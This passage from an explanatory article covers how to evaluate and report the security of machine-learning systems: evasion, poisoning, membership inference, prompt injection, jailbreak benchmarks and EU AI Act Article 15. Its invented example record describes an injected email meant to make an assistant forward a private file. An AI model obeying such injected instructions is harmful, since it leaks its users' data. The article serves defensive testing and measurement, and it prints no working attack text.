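Taking the minimum avoids this, but improving a system's resistance to any class of attack except the worst doesn't raise its score. Using the minimum also means assuming that 0.1 means the same thing in every column, when one number might be a share of emails and another a share of patients. And a system can score low because of a weakness that doesn't matter, such as membership leakage from a model trained entirely on public data.

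There is still a decent case for a single score. Most buyers can't interpret a dozen results, and without a summary a company may simply compare prices. A score can show whether a product is improving, and the RobustBench ranking shows how much a shared score can help a field. If an organisation knew how often each attack would occur and how much each success would cost, it could add up the expected losses and use the total as its score.

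Nobody has those figures for most attacks on models, and the frequencies would change as soon as attackers found the weak point. A published score also gives developers a reason to improve whichever component is easiest to raise. Better calibration could raise the Security Posture Score by several points without stopping any attacks. It makes more sense to set a minimum for each class that matters to the product, reject any system that misses one, and use a total only to compare the systems that remain.

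### Defences that affect other classes

Separate scores can also mislead because a defence against one class of attack may weaken the system against another. In the best-known example, Song, Shokri and Mittal found in 2019 that adversarial training could increase an attacker's advantage over guessing in membership inference by up to 4.5 times. An adversarially trained model's answers are often much more stable around training images than around new ones, which helps the attacker tell them apart.

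The effect doesn't hold in every setting. Jamie Hayes showed in 2020 that robust models can overfit more or less than ordinary ones, depending partly on the amount of training data. The leading robust image classifiers now train on tens of millions of generated images, so the 2019 figure may not apply to them. That figure is also an average accuracy, which is a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed records. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) extended the trade-off to attacks that reconstruct training images. The evidence justifies repeating the privacy tests after adding adversarial training, but it isn't strong enough to predict the results.

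Evasion defences also interact with backdoors. Cryptographic backdoors limit what robustness certificates can establish, while the noise used in randomised smoothing can disrupt some backdoors. A company therefore needs to test every class of attack on the same finished version of the system, with all its defences switched on, because an evasion result from one version and a privacy result from another don't describe any single product.

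### A record for each class

A table of results takes longer to read than a single score but keeps the information a buyer needs. For each class of attack, it should give the threat model, the strongest adaptive attack tried, the budget and number of attempts, the result with its uncertainty, any certificate, the loss in accuracy, and the date.

Here is such a record for an invented company that uses AI to handle suppliers' invoices. One model flags fraudulent invoices and learns from new ones each month, and an assistant reads suppliers' emails. All the figures are made up.

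| | Evasion | Poisoning | Membership inference | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat model** | A fraudster knows the model's weights and may change 10 words of an invoice | A supplier can add 100 invoices to 10,000 in the training data, and staff label them correctly | A rival can query the model and wants to know whether it learned from a certain contract | A stranger can send one email and wants the assistant to forward a private file |
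| **Strongest adaptive attack** | Gradient-guided choice of words | Invoices optimised against the company's defence, a vote among 50 models | LiRA, tested on 500 canaries | A language model that knows the defence and revises its emails |
| **Budget and attempts** | 5,000 trial changes for each of 500 invoices | 20 complete retraining runs | 64 shadow models | 100 attempts in each of 200 scenarios |
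| **Result** | 28% got through (95% range: 24–32%) | Fraud detection fell from 94% to 88% on average (85–91% across runs) | 9% of members found at 0.1% false positives (95% range: 6–12%) | Succeeded in 12% of scenarios (95% range: 8–17%) |
| **Certificate** | None | 60% of answers safe against 5 added invoices | None | None |
| **Accuracy cost** | 2 points | 3 points | None, since there is no defence | 4% of ordinary tasks fail |
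| **Date** | October 2026 | October 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |

The record shows, for example, that the poisoning certificate covers 5 added invoices, but the stated attacker can add 100. Crediting the company in a summary just for having a certificate would hide this gap. The record should also mention containment. If the payment software only sends money to accounts on an approved list, a prompt injection can't cause a payment to any other account, although it might still leak a file.

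The ranges account only for chance in which invoices or scenarios the testers used. They don't allow for a better attacker, who might get 60% of fraudulent invoices through. A perfect result needs a range too, because an attack that fails in all of 300 independent attempts could still have a success rate of about 1%.

The table omits model extraction because the company didn't test it, and the record should say so. Leaving it out of an average would have the same effect as assuming that the system resists extraction as well as it resists the other attacks on average. The date matters because the fraud model changes every month, and because attacks improve even against a model that stays the same.

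### Article 15 and the lack of a pass mark

European law will soon require some developers to produce evidence of this kind. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance.

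The article requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection, but hidden instructions from a stranger seem to fall under the general requirement. Jailbreaks are a less clear case, because the attacker is often an authorised user.

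These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum robust accuracy or maximum attack success rate. Under it, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and the Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. An existing international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to use formal proofs to assess a neural network's robustness, but the user must decide which property to prove and how much robustness is enough.

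MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released a first version of a jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. It measures the resilience gap, which is the difference in how safely a model answers hazardous requests with and without jailbreaks. The gap shows how much a set of attacks weakens a model, but a small gap doesn't mean the model is safe. If one model's share of safe answers falls from 95% to 80% under attack and another's falls from 70% to 65%, the second has the smaller gap, but the first is still safer under attack. The results also depend on the attacks in the set and on the program that judges the answers, and different judges can rank the same models differently.

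A universal pass mark would be hard to justify, because attacks that succeed 5% of the time might be tolerable against a spam filter but disastrous against a system that controls insulin doses. Until regulators or standards bodies set limits for particular uses, each developer has to choose a limit for each class of attack and defend it. The limit is more credible if the developer writes it down before seeing the test results.
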